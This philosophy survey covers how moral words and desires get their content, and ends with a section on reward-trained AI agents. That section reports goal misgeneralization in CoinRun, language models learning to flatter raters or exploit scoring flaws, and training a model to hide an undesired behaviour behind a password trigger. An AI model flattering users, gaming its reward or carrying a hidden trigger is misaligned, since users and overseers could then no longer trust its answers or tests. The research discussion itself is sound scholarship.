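The mechanisms in the first premise include ways of recognising clear instances, passing on roughly true beliefs, and deferring to experts. Martínez borrowed this kind of cluster from Boyd to explain what a peach detector represents. Boyd's own example is health, which no short list of properties defines. Medical research sometimes leads doctors to classify a case in a way nobody expected, and borderline cases remain even when all the facts are known.

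Boyd thinks goodness is similar. People need love and friendship, co-operation, some control over their own lives, art and recreation. In moderation, these goods support one another, and Boyd suggests that mutual respect, political democracy and access to education help to keep them together. An action is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens whatever unites them. He offers this as a plausible hypothesis and treats rightness and justice as derivative, without working out the details. On his theory, Irene probably wants to vote in whichever way would do most for this cluster of goods.

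Irene can fully understand the word "good" and still doubt that promoting these goods is always good. G. E. Moore took such doubts to show that goodness isn't a natural property. But as *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* explains, Boyd and his allies reply that a definition can be true without being true by virtue of meaning alone. For example, people understood the word "water" long before anyone knew that water is H₂O.

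The second premise is harder to defend. Most people have probably thought that moral laws come from God, and on Boyd's account they were wrong. He answers that Newtonian physicists referred to mass and energy despite being badly wrong about space and time. The divine right of kings is a more awkward example, because the welfare of kings and aristocrats, rather than that of people in general, seems to have regulated talk of that right. Boyd accepts this origin but argues that the doctrine would have been useless to kings unless talk of rights had often had something to do with other people's needs, just as racist theories of intelligence rely on a word that people already use for a real trait.

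This explains how "right" could refer to something other than the interests of the powerful, but those interests did influence its use for centuries. Choosing between the two regulators requires asking which uses people would correct. Villagers might stop calling something a right if they found that it only enriched a duke, but they wouldn't stop believing that hunger is bad if they found that this belief did nothing for him. These facts are about how people are disposed to revise what they say. Boyd's definition also refers to what certain mechanisms *tend* to bring about, much as Russell's definition of desire refers to what tends to end a behaviour-cycle. So Boyd's theory is causal, but it isn't clear that it makes reference depend on the past as such.

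### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons raised an objection that applies however one reads Boyd on this point. They adapted Putnam's story of a planet where XYZ replaces water. The people of Moral Twin Earth have words that sound like "good" and "right" and use them as we do. They consider what is "right" before deciding what to do, are normally disposed to do it, and praise and blame one another accordingly.

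Different properties regulate the word on the two planets, though. Suppose that on Earth the property is producing the most happiness, the example in the blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011). On Moral Twin Earth it is one that a non-consequentialist theory describes, such as conforming to certain duties whatever the results. Horgan and Timmons suggest that the difference might come from psychology, since the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy than we are.

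Now imagine that a traveller from Earth hears about a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one. She says that it would be right to do so. Her host says that it would not be right. They go on arguing after both have learned which properties regulate their words. The objection then has the following steps:

1. If causal regulation fixes reference, "right" refers to one property in the traveller's mouth and to another in her host's.
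2. If so, what he says doesn't contradict what she says, and both may be speaking the truth.
3. If they aren't contradicting each other, they don't really disagree.
4. They do really disagree.
5. So causal regulation doesn't fix what "right" refers to.

The story counts against causal origin because of its fourth premise, whose counterpart in Putnam's story is false. If the traveller says a glass contains no water and her host says it does, the argument ends when a chemist explains that the host's people use "water" for XYZ. Nobody thinks a similar announcement would settle what the surgeon should do. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen accordingly takes the core of the objection to be that causal theories of reference are plausible for names and natural kinds but not for moral terms.

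The story doesn't cleanly test the dependence claim, because the two peoples differ in their present feelings and habits as well as in their past. Even if "right" referred to different things on the two planets, that wouldn't show that the past was responsible. But if the word means the same on both, its meaning depends much less on what has regulated its use than on how people use it to decide what to do.

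### Replies to the objection

Janice Dowell and Jorn Sonderholm deny that the fourth premise, and the judgements behind it, are good evidence about meaning. Horgan and Timmons defend those judgements against Sonderholm in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Dowell argues that English speakers are competent to judge how English words apply, but nobody speaks the language of Moral Twin Earth, so nobody has the same authority about what its words mean. Muñoz agrees with Dowell in *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, which retells the story with pleasure regulating our "good" and beauty regulating theirs. Putnam's original case is less vulnerable to this objection, because there we are judging whether our own word "water" applies to XYZ.

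Dowell's reply weakens the objection as an argument about words. But the traveller can see, without being an authority on her host's language, that he is trying to stop what she is trying to bring about, just as someone who knows no Finnish can see that two Finns are quarrelling over a parking space.

But this kind of conflict doesn't require a shared meaning. If one flatmate wants the heating on and the other wants it off, they are at odds, but their desires are about different outcomes and neither has said anything false. As Clarke-Doane points out, two communities whose moral words pick out different properties would still disagree in action. The third premise is therefore doubtful, because the traveller and her host could disagree about what to do without contradicting each other. To methodically minded defenders of Boyd, it seems a better premise to resist than the fourth, which most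 people find hard to give up.

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson try to save the shared meaning instead. They argue that some properties are privileged candidates for reference, as Lewis thought natural properties were. If one moral property is far more privileged than its rivals, "right" could refer to it on both planets, and one of the two peoples would often be mistaken. Moral realists can welcome this result, but it reduces the role of causal history, since two different patterns of regulation lead to the same referent.

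Clarke-Doane objects to appeals of this kind with an example from Matti Eklund. Two communities have different words for "tasty", and one word picks out a more natural property, because the people who use it happen to like food that contains a certain chemical element. That wouldn't show that they have better taste. The example is convincing, but it concerns whether naturalness gives anyone a reason to act, and naturalness could favor a property as a word's referent without giving anyone such a reason. A more direct worry is that no moral property may be natural enough to be favored in this way. Boyd's cluster ranges from friendship to recreation, and it's hard to see why "right" should refer to it rather than to a slightly different cluster.

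*Good on Twin Earth* keeps the idea of regulation but changes what regulates. We defer to chemists about what water is, but we change our minds about justice when our moral theory changes, not when scientists tell us what it is. The paper therefore proposes that moral words refer to *normatively* significant kinds rather than kinds that matter for causal explanation. This fits how Irene thinks about her vote. But she and a juror on Moral Twin Earth might each develop the best moral theory they could and still end up with different kinds. Something would then have to determine which of them had found the significant one.

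### Knowing what both words refer to

Recent work has returned to what such cases show about realism. Sharon Street had argued against Boyd that another community's "good" could have designated a different property, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose use is better. According to Clarke-Doane, Timothy Williamson answers in *Good as Usual* (2025) that both communities may still be stating mind-independent truths. Boyd had made much the same point in 1988. Clarke-Doane agrees with them but thinks the result matters less than realists hope.

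Suppose Irene has lived on both planets and knows everything about both words. She knows that it is right in one sense to acquit the defendant and right in the other to convict him, but she still has to decide how to vote. Telling her that she *ought* to follow the first property doesn't help, because in the other planet's sense she ought to follow the second. Clarke-Doane concludes that no knowledge of moral facts settles what to do, and that even a complete theory of what words refer to wouldn't settle Irene's vote.

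His argument is about deliberation, but it also affects what we should say about Irene's values. If she lets the second property decide her vote whenever the two conflict, and feels ashamed when she has gone against it, then she cares about the second property, even though her English word "right" refers to the first. We can therefore use a theory of reference for moral words to learn what someone values only if the words she uses to describe her aims match what guides her choices, her feelings and her corrections of her own mistakes. They usually do match, but only because of how she is now.

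### Conceptual role

Ralph Wedgwood bases a moral term's meaning entirely on this present role. His theory is a form of conceptual role semantics. Chrisman explains in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics* that such theories account for meaning by the roles terms play in an interconnected practice of talking about the world and what to do in it. In *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, Wedgwood (2001) holds that a moral term's role in practical reasoning both distinguishes its meaning from those of other terms and determines which property or relation, if any, it stands for.

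The word "and" is a good model for the second job. Anyone who understands it is ready to infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and to infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet". Only one assignment of truth and falsity to sentences with "and" guarantees that these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood. The rules for using the word therefore fix what it contributes to the truth of a sentence, regardless of where anyone learned them.

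For a moral term, the corresponding argument is roughly this:

1. The meaning of a moral term consists in the basic rules for reasoning with it.
2. The basic rule for "the right thing to do" takes a person from judging that an act is the right thing to do to preferring or intending to do it.
3. The term stands for whatever property would make that step a correct one.
4. Exactly one property would do so.
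5. So the term stands for that property.

If this account works, it explains Moral Twin Earth. The traveller and her host follow the same rule, so they are talking about the same property, and at least one of them is wrong about the surgeon. A duplicate of Irene formed by chance in the jury room would also be talking about that property, as long as the word "right" guided the duplicate's decisions in the same way.

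The problem is with the third and fourth premises. Valid inferences with "and" preserve truth, but a preference isn't true or false, so the theory needs another standard for a correct step from judgement to preference. If the standard is that a preference should fit the person's other aims, the traveller's word and her host's may stand for different properties after all, since their aims differ. If the standard is independent of anyone's aims, the theory's defender is assuming that some preferences are correct in themselves, which is close to what "right" was supposed to mean. A moral realist may accept that, since she never promised to explain rightness in other terms, but it doesn't do much to explain how a pattern of use could make a word stand for one property rather than another.

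In *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2003) make the same point, arguing that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". They think that, on one reading of what it takes to understand a moral term, his account doesn't justify assigning the term any normative property.

Expressivists accept that moral judgements have this conceptual role but deny that they describe acts as having moral properties. On their view, to judge that an act is wrong is to have a practical attitude towards it. Clarke-Doane thinks that only a view of this kind can explain how a moral judgement settles what to do, because on such a view the question of what one ought to do *is* the question of what to do. But Irene seems to be trying to discover something, and an expressivist has to explain why she thinks that she could make up her mind, feel no further doubt and still be mistaken.

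One could also add more to the conceptual role. Besides acting on what she judges right, Irene thinks that cruelty counts against an act, that similar cases deserve similar treatment, and that her own convenience isn't a justification. The more of these connections a theory includes, the fewer properties will fit them all. But the people of Moral Twin Earth may not share all these connections, and if they don't, their word will no longer clearly mean the same as ours.

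### Truth conditions from natural selection

If neither causal regulation nor practical role easily selects a property, selected function might do it. William Harms argued for this in *Adaptation and Moral Realism* (2000), using a theory of content like Millikan's:

1. What a state or signal represents is the condition that explains how earlier ones of its type did what selection favoured them for doing.
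2. Natural selection favoured the making of moral judgements for some effect.
3. Such judgements normally had that effect only under certain conditions.
4. So moral judgements have truth conditions, which their history determines whatever anyone thinks about them.

Harms accepts that truths of this kind are relative to the history of a species. He thinks evolution gives morality a subject matter rather than exposing it as an illusion.

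The argument doesn't yet establish what Irene's judgements are about, because it doesn't specify the effect or the conditions. In *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, Sinclair (2012) tries to specify them. He proposes, as a plausible speculation, that the function of moral judgement is to co-ordinate people for their mutual benefit. For example, members of a group can all gain by removing one another's parasites. Grooming for ten minutes a day lets them stay mobile and avoid more predators, while grooming for two hours leaves them with fewer parasites. Some individuals do better with one arrangement and some with the other, but either is better than no grooming.

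People constantly face new problems like this, and natural selection is far too slow to settle each one. Fighting over them is wasteful. Moral discussion lets people negotiate by showing what they are prepared to do and what they will hold against others. For this to work, someone who judges an act wrong has to be inclined to avoid it herself and ready to say so.

Sinclair draws two conclusions about content. The function of judging an act wrong is partly to stop people from doing it, so the judgement has a directive content, which he puts roughly as an order to stop and to disapprove of the act. It also has a descriptive content:

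1. A state describes a condition if its function is to indicate that condition, or if the condition explains how the mechanisms that use the state normally succeeded in the past.
2. Judgements that an act is wrong have the function of steering people towards mutually beneficial patterns of co-operation that exclude the act.
3. They normally succeeded only when the act belonged to a mutually disadvantageous pattern.
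4. So the judgement that an act is wrong describes the act as part of such a pattern.

To defend the third step, Sinclair imagines a group that agrees to call wrong whatever sexual practices Anna calls wrong. Anna thinks all sex is wrong. The group co-ordinates quickly, but its members are frustrated and their numbers collapse. Sinclair argues that co-ordination alone isn't the function of moral judgements, so they have to be sensitive to which patterns benefit people. He compares them with a hen's food call, which signals to the chicks that there is food and brings them to it.

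Moral judgements may not be special in having both kinds of content. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that the core of Millikan's theory, combined with her account of states that have both, implies that every representation has both.

Mutual benefit also brings back the problem of sweetness and sugar. Sinclair measures benefit by the satisfaction of desires, but natural selection favoured co-operation because it helped people to leave descendants. In the past, judgements of wrongness steered people away from patterns that did badly on both measures, so the history doesn't show which measure those judgements describe.

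### Whether evolved content is moral content

Sinclair argues that the content he identifies differs from what people mean by "wrong", because someone could rationally believe that murder belongs to a mutually disadvantageous pattern and still wonder whether it is wrong. His result therefore doesn't establish descriptivism, the view that moral judgements represent the world as being a certain *moral* way. It doesn't establish expressivism either, because he has shown that moral judgements have some non-moral content, but not that this is their only content.

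Suppose two fishing towns agree to dump their waste where the current carries it to a third. Everyone who takes part gains. Tomas, who lives in one of the two towns, knows all this and says that the dumping is wrong. If "mutual" covers only the people who co-operate, then his judgement is false on the evolved content. But he isn't mistaken about the arrangement or about what he means by "wrong", and he is objecting to the misery of the third town. One could widen the relevant group to include that town, but the reason would be that people like Tomas care about outsiders. The story of groups that solved their own problems doesn't require the wider group.

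Joyce replied to Harms in 2001. Sinclair cites his paper for the idea that functions determine only the content of fairly simple states directly. A concept like *unicorn* gets its content from its links to simpler concepts, such as having four legs and a horn, and nothing may fit them all. This suggests an objection to Harms:

1. Selected functions directly fix only the contents of simple states.
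2. *Wrong* is a complex concept, and part of its content is that a wrong act is one that people must avoid, whether or not they care. In later work, Joyce calls this feature "practical clout".
3. The conditions under which moral judgements helped our ancestors don't have practical clout.
4. So those conditions aren't what makes it true that an act is wrong, and perhaps nothing is.

A follower of Harms would deny the second step and say that people merely *believe* that wrongness has practical clout, as they once believed that whales were fish. This is a fair reply if giving up the belief would leave the concept much as it was. But giving it up would probably change Irene's concept substantially. If she decided that nothing could require her to vote a particular way regardless of what she wanted, it's unclear what she would still be trying to find out.

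Sinclair thinks practical clout is a problem for descriptivists who accept teleosemantics. They would have to build moral content out of simpler contents, and no collection of plain descriptions seems to recommend or forbid anything. He tentatively concludes that expressivists have less to explain.

Bergman (2021), in *Bargaining and descriptive content*, goes further. He finds Sinclair's account of the evolution of morality plausible but thinks it leaves moral judgements with no descriptive content. He compares them to a desire for a sugary snack, which can succeed if there is a snack in the kitchen, if there is money for one, or if the person is willing to shoplift. No single condition has to hold for the desire to succeed in the normal way, so the desire doesn't describe any of them. Bergman argues that moral judgements work in the same way. They might, since a complaint can begin a negotiation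 that ends well for everyone even if the act complained of was harmless. If he is right, selected function can't supply the satisfaction condition that Irene's desire needs, however much we learn about her ancestors.

### Evolutionary debunking

Harms treated the evolution of morality as good news for moral truth. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, calls people who share this attitude optimists and contrasts them with pessimists, who think that evolutionary explanations undermine moral practice or some part of it. The best-known pessimistic argument is in Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She directs it at realists, who hold that some truths about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes:

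1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements people make.
2. If that influence had no relation to the independent truths, most of our evaluative judgements are probably off track.
3. If there was a relation, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
4. So realists can't give a satisfactory account of how selection relates to evaluative truth.

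To support the first premise, Street lists judgements that are common across cultures, for instance that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers, and that someone who has treated us well deserves the same in return. She then reverses them, and argues that creatures who saw kinship as a reason to harm someone would have attacked their young and died out. In her view, people inherited basic tendencies to feel that something calls for a certain response, rather than finished moral opinions, and chimpanzees seem to have some of these tendencies too. She says that her evolutionary claims are speculative.

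The third premise depends on comparing two explanations of why parents feel that they should protect their children. One is that parents who felt this way had more surviving offspring. The other adds that these parents were detecting a moral truth. As Sinclair summarises this kind of objection, the addition complicates the explanation without showing how detecting a moral truth helped them to reproduce.

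Street often says that selection shaped the *content* of our values, which could sound like a historical theory of content. But she is explaining why people accept one judgement and not another. Her reversed judgements show the difference. The judgement that kinship is a reason to do harm has a perfectly clear content, although selection would never have favoured anyone for making it. (Teleosemanticists can explain this by combining concepts that have functions of their own.)

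The second premise also requires that a judgement be about something other than whatever its origin has adjusted it to, since otherwise it could not be off track. In an example of Joyce's, someone correctly believes that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and then discovers that she believes it only because somebody slipped her a pill that produces this belief. She should doubt it, because her belief is about Napoleon and the pill had nothing to do with him. If the pill had also made the belief *about* whatever normally goes with swallowing it, she would have no such reason for doubt. Street's argument likewise assumes that when Irene judges a verdict right, the origin of her attitude doesn't itself determine what would make her judgement true.

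Harms denies this, because if past success fixes what moral judgements are about, it's no coincidence that they were often true in the conditions that shaped them. On this view, selection gave the judgements their subject, so it didn't have to lead our ancestors towards truths the judgements were already about. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) accordingly defends the relation that Street finds implausible and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

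This escape has drawbacks. If judgements about obligation are about whatever made them advantageous in small groups of ancestors, then someone who concludes, after long reflection, that a stranger's child matters as much as her own may simply be wrong about the facts. Reformers who thought they were correcting a common moral error would often have been introducing one. Irene, too, could learn exactly what had been advantageous for her ancestors and still have no idea how to vote. If she is as competent with the word "right" as anyone else, her uncertainty is evidence against the theory, for the same reason that Priya's indifference to sugar is evidence about what Priya wants.

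Constitutive theorists can agree with Street that origin doesn't fix content, but they needn't accept that most of our values could be mistaken. Under Lewis's principle of charity, an interpreter who concludes that people are wrong about nearly everything worth wanting has reason to doubt his interpretation. This limits how much error a debunking argument can establish, but only if the interpreter already has some standard for what is worth wanting, and Street could question where that standard came from.

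## Artificial agents trained by reward

Engineers can record an artificial system's training, change one detail and train the system again. Nobody can do this with human evolution to find out how moral judgements came to be about what they are about. Such experiments bear on theories of content even if artificial systems have no values in the full sense. On Scheffler's account, valuing requires emotions and beliefs about what is valuable, and a program that plays a video game may well have neither. But one can still ask whether training makes the program's behaviour aim at one thing rather than another.

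### Functions and goals

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a program called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. SmartCredit is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or *weights*. Lucie wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't learn this from a diagram of the network's roughly 150,000 connections, so the bank describes the training. Programmers gave the network millions of old cases and compared its output for each with the score a human assessor had chosen. The network then adjusted its weights to reduce the difference. With a different training set, the same program could have ended up evaluating people's political affiliation.

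Cappelen and Dever defend an externalist theory of content for such systems. They propose a teleofunctionalist hypothesis, which uses functions to explain what makes an output apply a predicate like "high risk" to someone. Lucie's case doesn't yet favour history over present organisation, because different training would also have produced different weights. It also leaves open whether the score is about creditworthiness or about what an assessor would have written. If the old assessors were unfair to young applicants, the network reduced its error by scoring them unfairly too. Its low score for a reliable young borrower is then wrong as an assessment of creditworthiness but right as a prediction of the assessor's verdict.

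A credit score may have a function even if the program that produces it has no goal, just as a heart has a function but no goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, holds that only some kinds of training produce goals. In *supervised learning*, the system is given the correct output for each input. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It meets Dretske's conditions for agency because it learned to respond selectively to features of its input, such as pandas. Butlin thinks this shows Dretske's conditions are too lenient.

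In *reinforcement learning*, the system receives a number, the reward, after each action, and its action affects the situation it faces next. It may have to give up a small reward now to reach a larger one later. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After acting, the system corrects its estimate by a signal much like the one in Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire:

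*signal = reward + γ × (estimate for the best next action) − (estimate for the action just taken)*

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and all estimates start at 0. The system opens a door, which earns nothing, then takes a coin worth 10, which ends the game. Taking the coin gives a signal of 10. If the system raises its estimate by the full amount, then the next time it opens the door the signal is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. It comes to favour opening the door, although this has never directly earned a reward.

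Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. On his account, a system has a goal if this kind of learning leads it to produce outputs because they contribute to greater reward over time. He adds that having a goal in this sense is not the same as a person having a goal in mind. The account is historical, so a system keeps its goals after engineers stop training it. On Schroeder's theory, by contrast, a system that could no longer learn from reward would have no desires.

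Butlin also considers a mimic, built by recording what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and using supervised learning to train a second system to do the same. He denies that the mimic is an agent, and accepts the parallel verdict about Swampman. He argues that accounts based on how a system chooses in the moment can't distinguish AlexNet from a program that learned Atari games by Q-learning, since neither does much reasoning. But the two do differ at present, because the game player's outputs lead step by step to high scores, while AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on the next. By this standard the mimic would also count as an agent, which seems reasonable if it avoids the same dangers and takes the same detours as the original. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* ties a richer form of agency to present architecture, suggesting that systems that use a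 model of their environment to search ahead may act for reasons.

### Language models and human feedback

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the second network's ratings serve as the model's rewards.

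Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this second stage can connect a model's outputs with the world. They distinguish its *proximate* function, predicting the next word, from *ultimate* functions that it performs by doing so. Whether a prediction is correct depends only on text. But if raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements, and a false statement then misrepresents the world. They do not claim that the model understands anything or has mental properties.

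Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reaches a similar view, applying the dependence claim to language models by asking which outcomes stabilised a model's dispositions during training. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone notices. A model that still names Warsaw succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, but fails if its task is to answer truthfully. For Williams, which task it has depends on how it learned. If two models happened to have the same weights, one from prediction alone and one from human feedback, the same answer would be a success for the first and a mistake for the second.

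But feedback rewards truth only so far as the raters recognise it. A rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the answer "Sydney". In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe this stage as training models to tell people what they want to hear. They conclude that language models do represent the world, but count the lack of direct pressure towards truth as an initial reason to doubt it. Raters are usually instructed to reward honesty, which might be a reason to treat truth, rather than approval, as the function. But the function would then depend partly on what the trainers intended, and Papineau and Millikan hoped to explain content without appealing to anyone's intentions.

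Even when a model's task is settled, it remains open what its internal states represent. A model might predict text by using a map of actual geography, or only the statistics of which place names occur together. Williams proposes altering the activity inside the network so that it matches one of these patterns more closely, then the other, to see which change affects the model's success more. When Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed the activity for a city's name away from the city's true coordinates, two models became worse at naming its country. But Williams points out that they didn't test the statistical pattern. They also counted true answers as successes, although neither model had received human feedback. In Williams's proposal, training determines what counts as success, and an experiment on the present network identifies what its states represent.

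### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on what reward does not determine. A neural network controls a character in CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for taking the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

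Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and those agents went on to find coins anywhere. Counting the coins an agent collects can be misleading, however. In another repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of the standard agent's successes were probably coins that lay in its path.

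Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts, an *actor* that chooses movements and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and the wall seemed to matter at least as much as the coin. The researchers then made the wall permeable, and the actor ran through it all 114 times it got that far. If the actor had been aiming at what the critic valued most, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

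The theories of desire already discussed would pick out different objects here.

| Where one looks | What the agent seems to aim at | Theory of desire that looks there |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered reward in training | The coin | Arpaly and Schroeder |
| What the critic expects to be rewarding | Being next to the end wall | Pober |
| What the actor's movements bring about | Moving right | Stalnaker |

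Schroeder and Stalnaker would also require representations or beliefs, which this agent may not have. Historical theories don't agree with one another either. Someone who followed Millikan's treatment of the frog would choose the coin, because running right helped only when there was a coin to reach, while someone who followed Papineau and looked for the most immediate regular effect would probably choose moving right. The same indeterminacy arises with sweetness and sugar, but here changing 2% of the training levels removes much of it.

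The agent ran right consistently across training runs with different random seeds, so chance doesn't explain the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn whichever substitute for the reward is simplest for them or comes up most often. In a maze experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A network that responded more readily to shape than to colour would presumably have gone for the line after the same rewards. If so, rewards alone do not fix what an agent comes to pursue, because that also depends on how the learner works.

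### The same behaviour under different instructions

In CoinRun, the researchers changed what the agent encountered in training. With language models, researchers can keep the behaviour in the training examples the same and change only the accompanying instructions. To stop models from learning bad habits, such as flattering users or exploiting flaws in a scoring system, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. In all four settings they tried, the models learned less of it and still acquired most of the intended skills. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting (2025)*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, found that adding a single general instruction to the training data reduced unwanted side effects.

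These results may arise because the models follow the prompt as an actor follows a script. Playing a cheat every night for a year does not usually turn an actor into one. Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt worked better the more strongly it drew out the bad behaviour before training. If a model already behaves badly on request, it needs little adjustment to match the examples, so training is less likely to change what it does without the request.

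*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that the effect is limited, since the unwanted behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts. Its remedy is a small set of examples, in varied contexts, that show the desired behaviour without the unwanted one. As in CoinRun, a few examples in which two things no longer occur together can change what a model learns from the rest. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses additional weights instead of prompts to bring out the unwanted trait during training. Much of this work fine-tunes models on example answers rather than training them by reward, and Butlin would deny that such training produces goals. Such studies are therefore better evidence about how habits generalise than about what an agent aims at.

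### Adding the whole training record

A historical theorist has a good reply to the inoculation experiments. Instructions are part of a model's history, so two models that learned from the same answers under different instructions have different histories. A difference in their later behavior is therefore not a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. Including instructions in the history doesn't make the claim trivial, because one can describe the instructions without mentioning the resulting network.

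Starting weights are harder to add to the history. Engineers usually give a network random weights before training, and these are also facts about its past. But the starting weights, the training data in order and the rule for adjusting the weights together determine the final weights, provided that any random choices made during training are recorded. Adding all of these to the history makes the sufficiency claim trivial again, because together they determine the network's present organisation.

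One could instead describe the starting network in general terms, for example as responding more readily to colour than to shape. That description isn't trivial, and it would help to predict that the maze agent will choose the yellow gem. But suppose an engineer later edits the trained weights so that the agent follows shape. The agent now heads for the red line, even though its starting network and past rewards are the same. A defender of the sufficiency claim can add the edit to the agent's history, but the only reason to add it is that it changed how the agent is organised now.

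To test the dependence claim, suppose that two teams train identical networks on CoinRun levels where the coin always touches the wall. One team's program rewards touching the coin, while the other's rewards touching the wall and ignores the coin. The character always touches both at the same moment, so both networks receive the same images and rewards at the same times and end up with the same weights. On a theory that an agent's aim depends on what produced its reward, the first agent aims at the coin and the second at the wall.

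That is hard to believe, because the only difference is a line of code that never affected the two networks differently. This case supports the dependence claim less than the case of the two fathers in the hospital does. Ben's past connects him with one girl and not the other, whereas both networks had equal contact with coins and walls. A historical theorist could reply that a selected function depends on what caused success, whether or not the agent could detect it. This would give the two networks different functions, but it doesn't follow that they have different goals.

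### A goal or only a disposition

The agent still runs right when the coin is moved, but it might do so only out of habit. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tests for an intention by whether the agent would still have reason to act if the outcome were certain anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants in order to make them grow if she would stop once she knew they would grow regardless. More exactly, an agent acts in order to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed under it.

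One could test the CoinRun agent by giving it the coin even when it stands still. If it then stood still, it had been running to get the coin. If it kept running, it might be aiming at something else, or it might be unable to take into account that it will get the coin anyway. Similarly, Alice would keep watering her plants if nobody had told her they were safe. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities only for an agent that is robustly optimal, and so adapts successfully when its situation changes. The CoinRun agent is plainly not robustly optimal.

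Langosco and colleagues offer a more interpretationist test. They compare how well an agent's path fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing some reward with how well it fits the hypothesis that it is following a fixed rule. In a simple grid, an agent that went to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and failed from a new starting point. The method requires an initial estimate of how likely each possible goal is, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in complicated settings.

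Another of their experiments gives better evidence of a goal than CoinRun does. They trained an agent in mazes that always had cheese in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent ignored it and went to the corner. A rule such as "keep moving up and right" would often fail in a maze, because the way to the corner may lead down or left first. Since the agent found the corner in new mazes, it is more natural to say that it aimed at the corner than that it habitually moved in one direction.

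Unusual conditions may also disrupt an agent instead of revealing its goal. If someone filled the screen with random dots and the character jumped on the spot, we would not conclude that jumping had been its goal. Moving the cheese is a fairer test because the agent remains competent afterwards. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly ask whether the outputs of language models are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. In 2024 they found the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

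A model may also behave consistently in every ordinary test and still have a disposition that none of the tests reveals. *Don't Inoculate Everything* describes a way to train a model so that the undesired behaviour appears mainly after a chosen password. A constitutive theorist who bases an agent's goals on its present dispositions has to count this hidden disposition too, and may need the training record to know which password to try.
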